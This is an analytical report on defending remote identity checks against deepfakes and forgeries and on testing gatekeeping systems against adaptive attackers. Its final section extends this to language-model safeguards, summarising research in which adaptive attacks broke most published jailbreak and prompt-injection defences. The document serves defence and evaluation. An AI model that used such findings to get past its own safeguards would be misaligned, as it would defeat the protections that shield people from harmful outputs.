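| Code sent to a validated address | The applicant can receive messages there | Relatives, housemates and mail-forwarding fraud |

### The chip in a passport or identity card

When a state issues a chipped passport, it computes a short digital fingerprint of the holder's details and portrait and signs it with its secret key. The bank's software recalculates the fingerprint from the chip's data and checks the signature with the state's public key. If a forger has changed one letter of the name, the fingerprints differ and the check fails. The software must also confirm that the public key belongs to the state by following a chain of signatures back to a key it already trusts.

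The result of a cryptographic check doesn't depend on the lighting or on how good image generators have become. Temoshok and colleagues exempt these checks from NIST's limits on document errors, and count a document as "superior" evidence only if the provider has verified its digital signature. Otherwise it is at best "strong", one category lower. The chip also supplies a clean digital portrait, which should help the face comparison systems that couldn't crop one out of a photographed card.

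But a stolen passport has a valid signature too. Passport chips have no PIN or similar lock that only the holder can open, so Temoshok and colleagues require providers to verify the holder in another way, such as face comparison or a mailed code. A thief therefore still has to defeat the liveness and face checks, but a forged card no longer helps. If a passport authority has accepted a morphed photo, that photo carries the state's valid signature. Das and colleagues consider failures at issuance rare but potentially systemic. They also warn that attackers can relay messages from a genuine chip elsewhere.

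Some national identity cards use a PIN, which solves part of the problem of confirming that the person presenting the card is its rightful holder. According to *Chaos Computer Club hacks Video-Ident* (erdgeist, 2022), an announcement by a German hackers' association, Germany's card had offered secure online identification for years, but hardly anyone used it. Use may have grown since. In 2026, Das and colleagues still described chip checks as unavailable in many remote settings because they require both a chipped document and a suitable reader.

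### Mobile driving licences and the EU wallet

A signed digital credential puts the same kind of evidence in a phone. For a mobile driving licence, the motor vehicle department signs the licence details and issues them to an app. When a bank asks for them, the holder unlocks the credential, and the phone sends the signed details with proof that it holds a key tied to them. Protected hardware stores that key so nobody can copy the credential to another phone.

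Such a credential can replace the selfie as well as the photographed card, because the holder has to unlock it. Temoshok and colleagues accept it as one way to verify an applicant without face comparison. It can also reveal less personal information. The EU's age-verification software, for example, lets people prove they are over a certain age without giving their name or exact date of birth, according to Linuxiac's *EU Age Verification Project Mandates Hardware-Bound Attestation* (2026).

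The credential doesn't show that the holder is acting freely, and a relative who knows the PIN can use it. Issuance is a larger concern. The French and German cybersecurity agencies' joint paper is about using remote identity checks to enrol people in EU wallets. If a deepfake passes that check, the attacker receives a genuine credential with a valid signature, which every service that accepts the credential will trust, and could use it to open accounts at many banks. The European Commission published rules on wallet enrolment in April 2026, according to the vendor Namirial's *9 months to the EUDI Wallet* (2026). How strictly countries apply those rules may matter more than the cryptography.

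EU countries were supposed to offer a digital identity wallet by 24 December 2026. A Latvian official said in Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) that practically none will meet the deadline, and the Commission is still developing the certification requirements. However, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that three countries had delivered one by mid-September. The official may have been speaking loosely, or may not count uncertified wallets.

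The EU's cybersecurity agency said early in the year that it did not expect a security standard for digital identity wallets by the end of 2026, according to Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* (2026). At a test event in late 2025, 74% of 570 tests between participants' systems succeeded, compared with 44% of 101 tests against the EU's reference software. These tests measured whether the systems could work together and did not assess their resistance to attack.

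Germany plans to launch its wallet, called d-you, on 2 January 2027 with around 40 partners (Liang, 2026, *Germany unveils national EUDI wallet ‘d-you’*). Stuttgarter Zeitung's *2027 geht es los* (2026) still gave that date. People should be able to open bank accounts with the wallet from the start, but using it will be voluntary, according to *EUDI-Wallet wird d-you* (Hesse, 2026). Estonians can likewise keep using their ID card or Mobile-ID, according to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, from the country's information system authority (RIA). In the United States, more than a dozen states issue mobile driving licences, but a bank with customers nationwide can't assume that an applicant has one. For now, banks in both Europe and the United States need another way to verify applicants.

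### Attestation from the phone

Device attestation addresses the untrusted-device problem, in which an attacker who controls the phone can replace the camera's video. The phone's protected hardware holds a secret key and uses it to sign a statement about whether the phone started with approved software. The bank's server checks the signature before it accepts the video. Altered software can report false information about itself but shouldn't be able to produce this signature, so hardware attestation should be harder to defeat than the checks for altered phones that Zhang and colleagues bypassed in 2021.

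Attestation does not check whether the face is real. An attacker can hold a tablet showing a deepfake in front of an unmodified phone, and the phone will correctly attest that it is unaltered. Attestation still forces the attacker back to presentation attacks, which the best liveness products detect well, so it is most useful to a bank that already has good liveness detection. It could fail if someone finds a flaw in the approved software or tampers with the camera.

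Apple already requires protected hardware for its version of attestation and Google is phasing it in, according to GrapheneOS posts that Tsai (2026) collected in *Attestation News*. The developers of GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused phone operating system, say banks and government services are the main adopters. They have an interest in the matter because Google's checks exclude their users, but other sources also show attestation spreading to public services. Linuxiac reports that the EU's age-verification project has made hardware-bound attestation mandatory, and Holwerda (2026), in *European digital ID wallets are a gift to Google and Apple*, quotes a warning that European wallets rely on the two companies for it.

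As critics fairly point out, a phone with a hardened operating system can fail the companies' checks, while an approved phone with out-of-date software may pass. Recent complaints concern payments rather than identity checks, but they show who can be shut out. In *Wero payments and Play Integrity checks in the Dutch ASN Bank app* (2026), a community report based on users' posts, some customers of the Dutch bank ASN say its app has intermittently blocked payments on phones without Google certification since October. Keverenge (2026) reported in *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives* that GrapheneOS users also can't pay through Google Wallet, and that about 35% of them live in North America, where they have few alternatives.

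These users are probably a small share of a bank's customers. People who apply from a desktop computer, or whose phone is too old for hardware attestation, may be a larger group. A bank could run an extra check when attestation is missing instead of refusing the applicant, but attackers without attestation would then also get the extra check instead of a refusal.

### Records and a letter in the post

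A record lookup only shows that an identity exists, so a thief with someone's real details will pass it. Sending a code to an address on record also tests whether the applicant can receive messages there. Temoshok and colleagues require at least six digits, so a single guess has at most a one in a million chance of being right. A code sent to a phone expires after ten minutes, and one sent by post within the contiguous United States expires after 21 days. For strong and superior documents, the code has to go to a postal address that appears on the document and that an authoritative source has confirmed.

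This defence works best against attackers who want many accounts. The man who opened 47 accounts at ABN AMRO would have had to intercept letters to dozens of addresses, which is much harder than editing another selfie. People close to the victim can defeat it most easily. Temoshok and colleagues warn that relatives can intercept the letter, as can criminals who have the victim's mail forwarded. A real applicant deceived by a fake employer may also pass the code on.

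Mailed codes need no new technology or particular phone, and NIST already accepts them for remote checks, including when face comparison has failed. But they delay opening an account by days, which gives banks that compete to open accounts in minutes a reason to avoid them. They also don't help people who have just moved or have no fixed address.

### Are people better at it?

Human reviewers can be fooled too, though many services treat them as the safe fallback when a software check is inconclusive. Germany's Video-Ident services have an operator or software check applicants over video as they show an identity document. In August 2022 Martin Tschirsich, a researcher with the Chaos Computer Club, reported that he had got past six of these services, fooling both operators and software. According to erdgeist, he used simple, long-established techniques rather than a polished deepfake. He then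 opened the electronic health record of a test subject who knew about the experiment, and could see prescriptions, sick notes and diagnoses.

The failures at six services can't be blamed on one careless company. The announcement doesn't give the number of failed attempts, so readers can't calculate a success rate from it. The club also said that Tschirsich could in principle have opened the records of any of Germany's 73 million publicly insured people, but that goes further than the evidence, since he would have had to pass as each of them.

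Gematik, the agency that runs Germany's digital health network, banned Video-Ident from the network until further notice. The industry association Bitkom objected that Gematik had blocked every provider instead of working with those under suspicion, and that patients now had to visit an insurer's branch or a post office. By December, Nect (2022), a Hamburg vendor, said that insurers could again use its automated face-and-document method for registration in their online offices. Gematik later approved an alternative to image checks, a digital identity service that lets people use health cards and electronic ID cards through their phones, according to its supplier, Deutsche Telekom (*Gematik*). Insurers had to offer digital identities from 2024, and the service's first customer, Barmer, had 8.7 million policyholders.

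Controlled studies also give little reason to treat people as a safe fallback. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them and accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else. They did no better than students in a second experiment, and longer experience didn't help. Some officers were very accurate, though, so a bank would do better to choose reviewers by test results than by years of service.

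People seem to be even worse at recognising deepfakes. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined results from 56 papers and found an average accuracy of about 56%, not significantly better than guessing. The fakes and test conditions varied widely, and few participants were trained reviewers doing identity checks. But fakes have improved since most of those experiments.

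Suppose the bank from earlier examples, whose software refuses 930 attackers and lets 70 through, sends every refusal to a reviewer. If the reviewers accept 14% of the attackers they see, another 130 get in, for a total of 200. The real number would depend on how crude the refused attacks were. Still, a bank that measures only its software's error rate could miss most of the attackers it admits.

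Temoshok and colleagues require providers to train reviewers, including on relatives, twins and look-alikes, and to test them every year. They set no minimum accuracy. For video calls, they also require random requests, such as asking the applicant to move an object in front of their face. Firc and colleagues found that covering the face with a hand made one face-swapping program harder for software to detect. Asking applicants to move an object in front of their face may therefore be a poor choice, although a person might notice flaws that the software missed.

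One clear advantage people have over software is that they may notice when an applicant seems distressed or confused, which can be a sign of coercion.

### Who gets turned away

People who struggle with one kind of check often struggle with the others. Temoshok and colleagues list people who may need help from a "trusted referee", a trained person who can make exceptions. The list includes disabled and older people, homeless people, victims of identity theft or natural disasters, and people who lack documents, devices, a bank account or a credit history. Someone who has lost their home in a flood may have no passport to scan, no phone to hold a digital wallet and no address to receive a letter.

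The guidelines recommend offering trusted referees but don't require it. They also recommend letting someone else vouch for the applicant, though that person must pass an identity check at the same level or higher. Providers must give people an easy-to-find way to complain about a refusal.

Image checks already turn away many of the same people, so replacing them wouldn't always exclude more people. In the DHS study that SAIC cites, the median combination of products accepted fewer than half of genuine users. A person whose card is worn but whose chip still works would be better off with a chip check.

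Refusals can also fall unevenly across groups. NIST's rule that no group may fare more than 25% worse than the whole population still allows larger differences between two groups. Suppose half of applicants are women, and the system fails to match 0.75% of women but only 0.45% of men. The overall rate is 0.6%, so the system complies even though it refuses women 67% more often than men. The provider has to use one threshold for everybody, so it can't correct the difference by being more lenient with one group.

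Higher false match rates harm a group in a different way, by making its members easier to impersonate. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) found that these rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates differed much less. Algorithms have improved since, but differences of that size would far exceed NIST's 25% limit.

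The rule applies only to biometrics. Document validation has much higher error rates, and the rule doesn't prevent those errors from falling on one group. Suppose 90% of applicants have a common type of card and the software wrongly refuses 5% of them, while the other 10% have a foreign card and it wrongly refuses 55% of them. The overall rate is 10%, which meets NIST's limit, even though most people with the foreign card can't get an account. For immigrants, that could matter more than any difference in face comparison.

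### Replace image checks, or keep them as one layer?

The case for replacing image checks with digital signatures is that a better image generator can defeat a forgery detector but doesn't help anyone forge a passport's digital signature. Signed credentials can also let applicants reveal only the details a service needs, whereas a video check shows the service their face and the whole document. The Chaos Computer Club wanted services to abandon Video-Ident for all sensitive uses. That seems right for health records, because a bank can refund stolen money but a leaked diagnosis can't be made private again.

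The case for keeping image checks is partly practical. Too few people have a digital identity wallet in 2026 for a bank to require one, and enrolling in a wallet may itself depend on image checks. A bank that reads a passport chip must still link the passport to the applicant, usually with a face check. Das and colleagues argue for systems that don't rely on visual inspection alone, which still allows it as one source of evidence.

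When a bank offers both routes, attackers will choose the easier one. If it lets people without chipped documents send photographs, it can't tell who really lacks a chip. Suppose 60% of its 99,000 genuine applicants use a chip or a wallet and all of them get in, while all 1,000 attackers send photographs. At the middle setting from the earlier example, where the system accepts 7% of attacks, 70 attackers still get in, the same number as if the bank had offered only the photograph route.

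It does make a stricter image check practical, because only 39,600 genuine applicants now send photographs. The strict setting accepts 1% of attacks and refuses 15% of genuine applicants, so 10 attackers get in and the bank refuses 5,940 genuine applicants, compared with 14,850 if everyone sent photographs. That is only 990 more refusals than the middle setting produced when everyone sent photographs, and it keeps out 60 more attackers.

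But all 5,940 come from the group without a chip or a wallet, which probably includes many of the people on NIST's list. Closing the photograph route would keep out the last 10 attackers but turn away all 39,600 people in that group. A bank that chooses the strict setting should therefore spend some of what it saves on another way in for the people it refuses. A visit to a branch or post office, which Bitkom called an unnecessary hurdle, is reasonable as a fallback for a few thousand people rather than the only route for everyone.

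## How should a gatekeeping model be tested when attackers adapt?

A gatekeeping model, such as the software in an identity check, decides who or what gets in. Attackers can learn from a refusal, change something and try again, which a test with a fixed set of fakes doesn't capture. If a model accepts 7% of the fakes in such a test, the share of attackers who get in within ten tries could be 7% or 90%, depending on how they use those tries. A bank can narrow that range by having skilled people attack its whole system repeatedly, though it needs other tests to find out how often real attackers succeed.

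### Why a test score does not limit losses

A laboratory error rate applies to the fakes used in the test. To predict next year's false accounts from it, a bank has to assume that attackers will use the same mix of methods as the test, make no more attempts than it has allowed for, and learn nothing from each other. Critics of fixed tests argue that attackers choose the weakest step, retry after a refusal and share what works. The bank also isn't told which fakes it accepted, so it can't easily correct a bad estimate.

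Suppose a laboratory tests a system with 500 masks and 500 forged cards, and the system accepts 1% of the masks and 10% of the cards. That is 55 of 1,000 attacks, or 5.5%. If 1,000 people then attack a bank that uses the system, all with forged cards, about 100 will get in. The laboratory's measurements were correct, but the attackers used a different mix of methods. If attackers invent a method the laboratory didn't try, the system may accept more than 10% of attacks.

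A system's security depends on its weakest route, meaning the easiest set of steps that would get an attacker an account. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems*, argue that the most vulnerable module sets the security of the whole system, but an attacker who must pass several steps in a row has to defeat all of them. A thief with a genuine passport can ignore document validation but still has to pass liveness detection and face comparison. Biometric Update reported that in the latest DHS tests, ten of 16 face comparison systems met every pass mark, while only one of seven document systems did. At a bank with typical products, a forged card that shows the attacker's own face may well be the weakest route.

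Many attackers don't seem to look for it. Persona (2026), the vendor that runs Anthropic's identity checks, analysed about 27 million selfies from early 2026 that failed its liveness checks for fraud-related reasons.

| | No AI-generated content | AI-generated content |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation attacks | 17.9 million (66.2%) | 5.4 million (20%) |
| Injection attacks | 2.8 million (10.3%) | 0.95 million (3.5%) |

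Two-thirds of the attempts were presentation attacks without AI content. Coco Tang, a product architect at the company, said some fraud rings launch hundreds of thousands of attacks and hope something gets through, which she called "fraud slop". These attackers seem to choose the cheapest method. But Tang said good AI selfies and injection attacks tend to appear when the target is valuable. A bank should therefore take the weakest-route argument most seriously where a successful attacker has the most to gain.

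### What ten tries do to a 7% acceptance rate

A guard at a border gate may notice someone who keeps failing. *Face Presentation Attack Detection*, a 2022 survey chapter, points out that people attacking an identity app work in private, where attempts are easy to make and repeat.

If a system accepts a share *p* of attempts and every attempt is independent, the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in *n* tries is:

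1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attacker has ten independent tries, each with a 7% chance of acceptance, the chance of getting in at least once is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. About 516 of the bank's 1,000 attackers would get in, compared with 70 if each had a single try.

However, real attempts are seldom independent, because some attackers are much better than others and some learn as they go. The table shows five invented cases in which exactly 7% of first attempts succeed.

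| How the attempts are related | In by try 1 | In by try 3 | In by try 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers learn, and their chance rises by 3 percentage points after each refusal | 7% | 27% | 90% |
| Every attempt is independent | 7% | 20% | 52% |
| Half of attackers succeed on 14% of tries, and the rest never do | 7% | 18% | 39% |
| One attacker in ten succeeds on 70% of tries, and the rest never do | 7% | 10% | 10% |
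| Each attacker gets the same answer every time | 7% | 7% | 7% |

These cases all produce the same result in a test that allows each attacker only one try, but the number of false accounts ranges from 70 to about 900.

There is some evidence that errors cluster. When Howard and colleagues tested liveness detection in low light, one system refused 66% of genuine users on one model of phone and 4% on another. Errors with attackers may behave differently, but the result suggests that errors depend on lasting features of the software and equipment. If so, treating attempts as independent probably overstates what an attacker gains by repeating the same attack, and could understate what they gain by changing something each time.

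Testers can measure how retries affect attackers' success by letting each member of the test team keep trying, up to the bank's own retry limit, and reporting the share who have succeeded after one, three and ten attempts. They should do the same with genuine users, because a limit that stops attackers can also lock out someone with a scratched card.

Persona lets its customers decide how many attempts a user gets, and recommends a limit. But a limit on each application doesn't stop someone from starting another in a different name. A fraud ring that makes 200,000 attempts against a system that accepts 0.1% of them still gets about 200 accounts. The man who opened 47 accounts at ABN AMRO didn't need many attempts under each name if he had enough names to use. So a bank also needs to recognise related applications, for example by looking for similar images across different customers, as Persona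 suggests.

### What attackers share and what the bank doesn't learn

In the last row of the table, retries are useless because each attacker always gets the same answer. But 70 of the 1,000 attackers have a method that works every time. If they sell it to the other 930, and it works equally well for the buyers, all 1,000 get in. So consistent software protects a bank against retries but makes a successful method more valuable to share.

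OnlyFake's business and the online communities that discuss injection attacks show that attackers trade methods and materials. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Web fraud enters a new age* that complete synthetic identities sell on dark web marketplaces for as little as $200. Persona mentioned packages of personal details, documents and video selfies offered for $12 in early 2025. These sellers' prices show that a market exists, but not that the goods work. According to Persona, many of the videos come from people who were tricked into recording a selfie, or paid to record one without being fully told why.

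Successful attacks mostly go unlabeled, so a lack of fraud reports proves little. FaceTec says in its *Liveness Detection Security Report* (2023) that it performs over a billion checks a year and has never had a fraud report from a customer with a properly deployed, up-to-date version. But customers can't report impostors they haven't noticed. Counting only proper deployments could also exclude some of the failures that matter most to a bank.

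Persona's figures have the same limitation, because they include only selfies that its software refused. Suppose, for illustration, that every refusal was correct and the software catches 95% of presentation attacks but only 50% of injection attacks. It would then have missed about 1.2 million presentation attacks and 3.75 million injections. Injections would be 14% of the attacks it caught but 75% of those it missed. A vendor that set its priorities from its own detections would work mainly on presentation attacks, most of which it already stops.

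### Tiny pixel changes and ordinary tricks

Much academic work on defeating machine-learning models concerns adversarial examples. These are inputs altered to make a model give the wrong answer, with changes so small that a person may not notice them. Researchers often find these changes using gradients, which measure how the model's output would respond to a slight change in each part of the input. Calculating gradients directly requires access to the model's internals, which someone applying for a bank account doesn't have.

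Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that actual attackers use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial examples. When Apruzzese and colleagues (2023) presented the work at a conference, they said they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, and found no real incident involving adversarial examples or gradients.

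They then examined data from a security company's detector of phishing websites. In July 2022, about 9,000 phishing pages left the model uncertain and needed an expert's review. The vast majority were unlike anything in the model's training data. The researchers looked closely at a small subset of the rest and found tricks that attackers had known for decades.

They also studied a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few attempts as possible. The winning team needed 320 attempts and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winner was the last. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by the number of attempts, but a criminal who can automate attempts may care more about the hours of work. Among the 88 papers on attacking or defending machine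 learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none of the three included the cost of people's work.

Later papers in other areas of security mostly agree. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world cases, mainly from a list kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. It argues that such cases can overstate the danger, partly because academics carried out some of the attacks without malice and others wouldn't have achieved what a real attacker wanted. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about software that detects network intrusions, noting that outsiders can't see the model and that the system isn't built to answer their queries.

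*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) offers a partial counterargument. Hiding a model's internals is not a complete defence, because attackers who can't calculate gradients may still search by trial and error, though more slowly, keeping whatever changes help. An identity check is also easier to query than an intrusion detector, since anyone can apply for an account.

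For face checks, Xu and colleagues rate adversarial examples as a low-likelihood threat, injected recordings as medium, and presentation attacks and deepfakes as high. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. Persona's data partly contradict them, because the company caught nearly three times as many injected selfies without AI content as with it. But the data support the broader view that ordinary methods are more common than sophisticated ones, at least among the attacks Persona catches.

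A bank whose document check accepts 10% of ordinary forgeries should fix that before worrying about invisible pixel changes. But Apruzzese and colleagues ended their talk by saying that they couldn't yet prove the claim in their title, "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients." Incident databases contain only attacks that somebody noticed, and invisible pixel changes are designed to be hard to notice. Persona says that attackers now use AI to overcome some technical obstacles, so a method that was too much trouble in 2022 may be worth a criminal's time in 2026.

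### What each kind of test can measure

A bank needs more than one test to find out whether a skilled attacker can get in, how often typical attackers do, and whether the latest update made the model worse. The table compares six testing methods.

| Method | What it can measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end test of the deployed system | Share of the chosen attacks that open an account at the bank's own settings | Attacks that the testers didn't choose |
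| Adaptive red team (hired attackers who change method after each failure) | Whether skilled people can get in, and how much time and how many tries they need | How many real attackers have the same skill |
| Public bounty | Whether outsiders can find a weakness that the vendor missed | The acceptance rate, and weaknesses that people keep for themselves |
| Planted test attacks in live traffic | Acceptance rate of known fakes in normal operation | Attacks unlike the planted ones |
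| Retest after an update | Whether the update weakened the defence against earlier attacks | New attacks, unless testers add them |
| Shared incident records | Methods that other organisations have seen | Attacks that nobody detected |

An end-to-end test is the natural starting point because vendors' components can fail in combination. ISO/IEC's rules for liveness tests, reproduced on the Czech standards site nlfnorm.cz, require testers to report whether they evaluated one subsystem or the full system. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, makes the general criticism that researchers often study models in isolation, although companies use them as parts of larger systems.

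A deployed model can be safer or more dangerous than it looks when tested alone, because the rest of the system also affects whether an attack succeeds. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers, the first of which block attacks at scale, including ones that rely on many queries. The result is also delayed, which makes it harder for an attacker to learn from it. A test of the model alone would miss these protections. It would also miss weaknesses, such as a hurried reviewer who overrules the software or an app that reuses a picture the server never checked.

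Howard and colleagues distinguish tests on stored images, which are cheap and easy to repeat, from tests that collect new images in realistic conditions. They also warn that developers can train on public datasets, which inflates scores on those datasets. Because realistic tests cost more, a sensible bank would test on stored images often and commission a realistic test less often.

A red team is the best substitute for an attacker who adapts. It should know how the defence works, have a fixed amount of time, and report its failures as well as its successes. A bank learns much more from "one success after nine days and 140 attempts" than from "vulnerable". The draft standard for injection attacks already comes close to this, because evaluators have 25 person-days to find a repeatable attack. But a team that fails in 25 person-days hasn't measured an acceptance rate, and a more skilled team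 might succeed in three.

A public bounty brings in more people. By 2023, FaceTec was offering a total of $600,000 for attacks that beat its software. The company says people made over 110,000 attempts in two years. It also says it has paid two bounties, both in 2020 for attacks in the cheapest class, and that it then fixed the weakness.

Two successes in 110,000 attempts would be a rate of about 0.002%, but that isn't an APCER. About 88,000 of the attempts were also in the cheapest class, many presumably by amateurs. The individual prizes were $30,000 to $60,000, and a criminal with a working method might make more by using it. The bounty also didn't find everything. Zhang and colleagues' survey of phone apps, which began in 2021, included FaceTec's software and led to further fixes. The company's claim that its competitors avoid bounties because their products would quickly fail is advertising.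 Still, a vendor that pays strangers to attack its product takes a risk that a fixed test doesn't involve, and two paid claims are good evidence that the programme found something useful.

A bank could measure how often it accepts fakes in live use by planting its own among real applications. Staff would volunteer their identities, a small group would prepare known forgeries and deepfakes, and the reviewers wouldn't know which applications were tests. If the bank planted 300 independent fakes and accepted none, it could be 95% confident that its acceptance rate for fakes of that kind was no higher than about 1%. Repeating the test every quarter would show whether the rate was changing. The bank would need its vendors' agreement. It would also have to close any accounts opened by the tests and prevent false alerts to credit agencies or the police.

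Planted fakes don't show how many of the attackers' own fakes get through. To estimate that number, the bank could compare two detection methods that work in different ways. Suppose that over a year, document software catches 400 frauds and a search for reused images catches 300, with 200 caught by both, and investigators confirm them all. The image search caught half of the frauds that the document software caught. If the methods are independent, it also caught about half of all frauds, so there were about 600 in total. The two methods found 500 between them, so about 100 got past both. The real number is probably higher, because the same skilful fakes are likely to defeat both methods, but a rough minimum is still better than treating undetected fraud as zero.

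Organisations could learn from each other's incident records if the records described attacks in the same way. At present, "deepfake" means different things in different companies' statistics. In September 2026, Persona and researchers at the University at Buffalo launched a Digital Taxonomy of Fraud, which should help with this problem. *Beyond ‘deepfake’* (Singal, 2026) describes the taxonomy as a common language for selfie fraud.

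Companies can use the same names for attacks and still produce counts that aren't comparable, as Persona's report shows. Persona counts every attempt, so one persistent attacker can appear many times. Its customers also set their own thresholds, so a selfie that one rejects might pass at another. Companies that share records should agree on what counts as one incident and include the attacks they discovered only after accepting them. Those late discoveries are the most useful records for other companies, but companies also have the most reason to withhold them.

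### Should test attacks stay secret?

NIST left some of the attacks in its 2023 liveness evaluation unnamed so that developers couldn't tune their software to them. Ngan and colleagues' results for those attacks are therefore probably a better guide to how the software handles unexpected attacks. NIST also avoided publishing a list of attacks that defeat most products.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. A bank can see that even the best algorithm had serious trouble with "type 4", but it can't judge whether its own attackers are likely to use type 4. Other researchers can't repeat the test, and a developer that doesn't know what its software missed will find it hard to improve it.

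A secret test also becomes less informative each time a vendor takes it. A product that accepts 2% of attacks has about a 5% chance of rejecting all the attacks in a test of 150 independent attempts. If the vendor enters ten slightly different but equally good versions, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 39%. The vendor can then advertise that version without having seen any test images. Test organisers should therefore limit entries, publish every result and replace some of the attacks each time.

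Testers can hide their masks for the same reason that an examiner hides the questions, which is to make the score reflect what the student knows. But a defence that relies on secrecy may fail as soon as someone works it out. The fairest test would combine hidden attacks with attackers who know how the product works. After a year or two, when developers have had time to respond, NIST could also name the general category of each attack while still withholding the images and how it made them.

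### The expansion of RIVR

Kimery (2026) reported on 21 September that DHS is extending its Remote Identity Validation Rally to cover deepfakes and AI-generated IDs. DHS is taking applications in stages for tests of document validation, selfie matching and attack detection, and for a part of the programme that shares deepfake data.

The expansion addresses a large gap. According to *Inside DHS's RIVR* (Singal, 2026), the existing document test uses smartphone images of IDs, and it apparently leaves out ready-made pictures like OnlyFake's. The new results will be relevant to those forgeries if DHS submits AI-generated documents as files. If it photographs printed copies instead, the results will depend more on how well the software recognises printing.

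A product that detects a deepfake shown on a tablet may be detecting the tablet rather than the deepfake, so DHS would learn more by testing injected deepfakes separately from displayed ones. Shared deepfake data could help smaller vendors that have few examples of their own, but DHS should then use different deepfakes for the scored test.

Even a much broader test would use attacks that DHS had chosen beforehand. DHS could add a short adaptive stage, in which testers see a product's refusals and have a few days to adjust their attacks. That would make the products harder to rank, because each would face somewhat different attacks, but DHS could publish the fixed and adaptive results side by side.

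### Which lessons apply to other gatekeeping models?

Language models also have gatekeepers. Some safeguards are meant to stop users from getting harmful information, and others to stop instructions hidden in a document or web page from taking control of the model. Developers often test these safeguards on a fixed collection of earlier attacks, much as a laboratory tests liveness detection with a fixed set of masks.

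*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time. In the study's contest, which had over 500 participants, human attackers succeeded in every scenario, including those where attacks that weren't adapted to the defence had all failed.

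A near-perfect score on old attacks was therefore almost no evidence of resistance to new ones. This matters for developers of identity checks, but it doesn't mean that 90% of adaptive attackers would defeat a good face check. Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had plentiful computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not what resources that would take. They also tested each defence by itself, while a deployed product may have several.

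This is nearly the opposite of Apruzzese and colleagues' approach, which starts from the resources an attack takes and what a real attacker would bother to do. Which approach is better depends largely on how much damage one successful attack does. Persona says that a single missed attack costs some of its customers a few dollars and others tens of thousands. A company that loses $5 per false account can reasonably plan for typical attackers. An AI developer whose model could help someone make a weapon should plan for the most capable ones, especially since a person who gets a dangerous answer can pass it on to others, who then don't need to defeat the safeguard.

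Adaptive testing should be easier for language models than for identity verification. Developers can try many thousands of attacks without making a mask or recruiting volunteers, so they have less excuse for relying on a fixed list. Attackers can try just as many, and banning an account does little to stop them if they can easily open another.

The comparison fails when an identity check can use signed evidence, such as the data in a passport chip, because the quality of a forgery no longer matters. A safeguard on a language model usually has no equivalent, because no authority can certify that a request is harmless by signing it. Malware detectors have a similar problem, because a valid signature can show who released a program and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the program is safe.

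AI developers can avoid part of this difficulty by checking the user as well as the request, as OpenAI does for its Daybreak programme. A signed credential could be strong evidence of who is asking for help with security work, but the developer would still have to judge what that person is likely to do with the answer.
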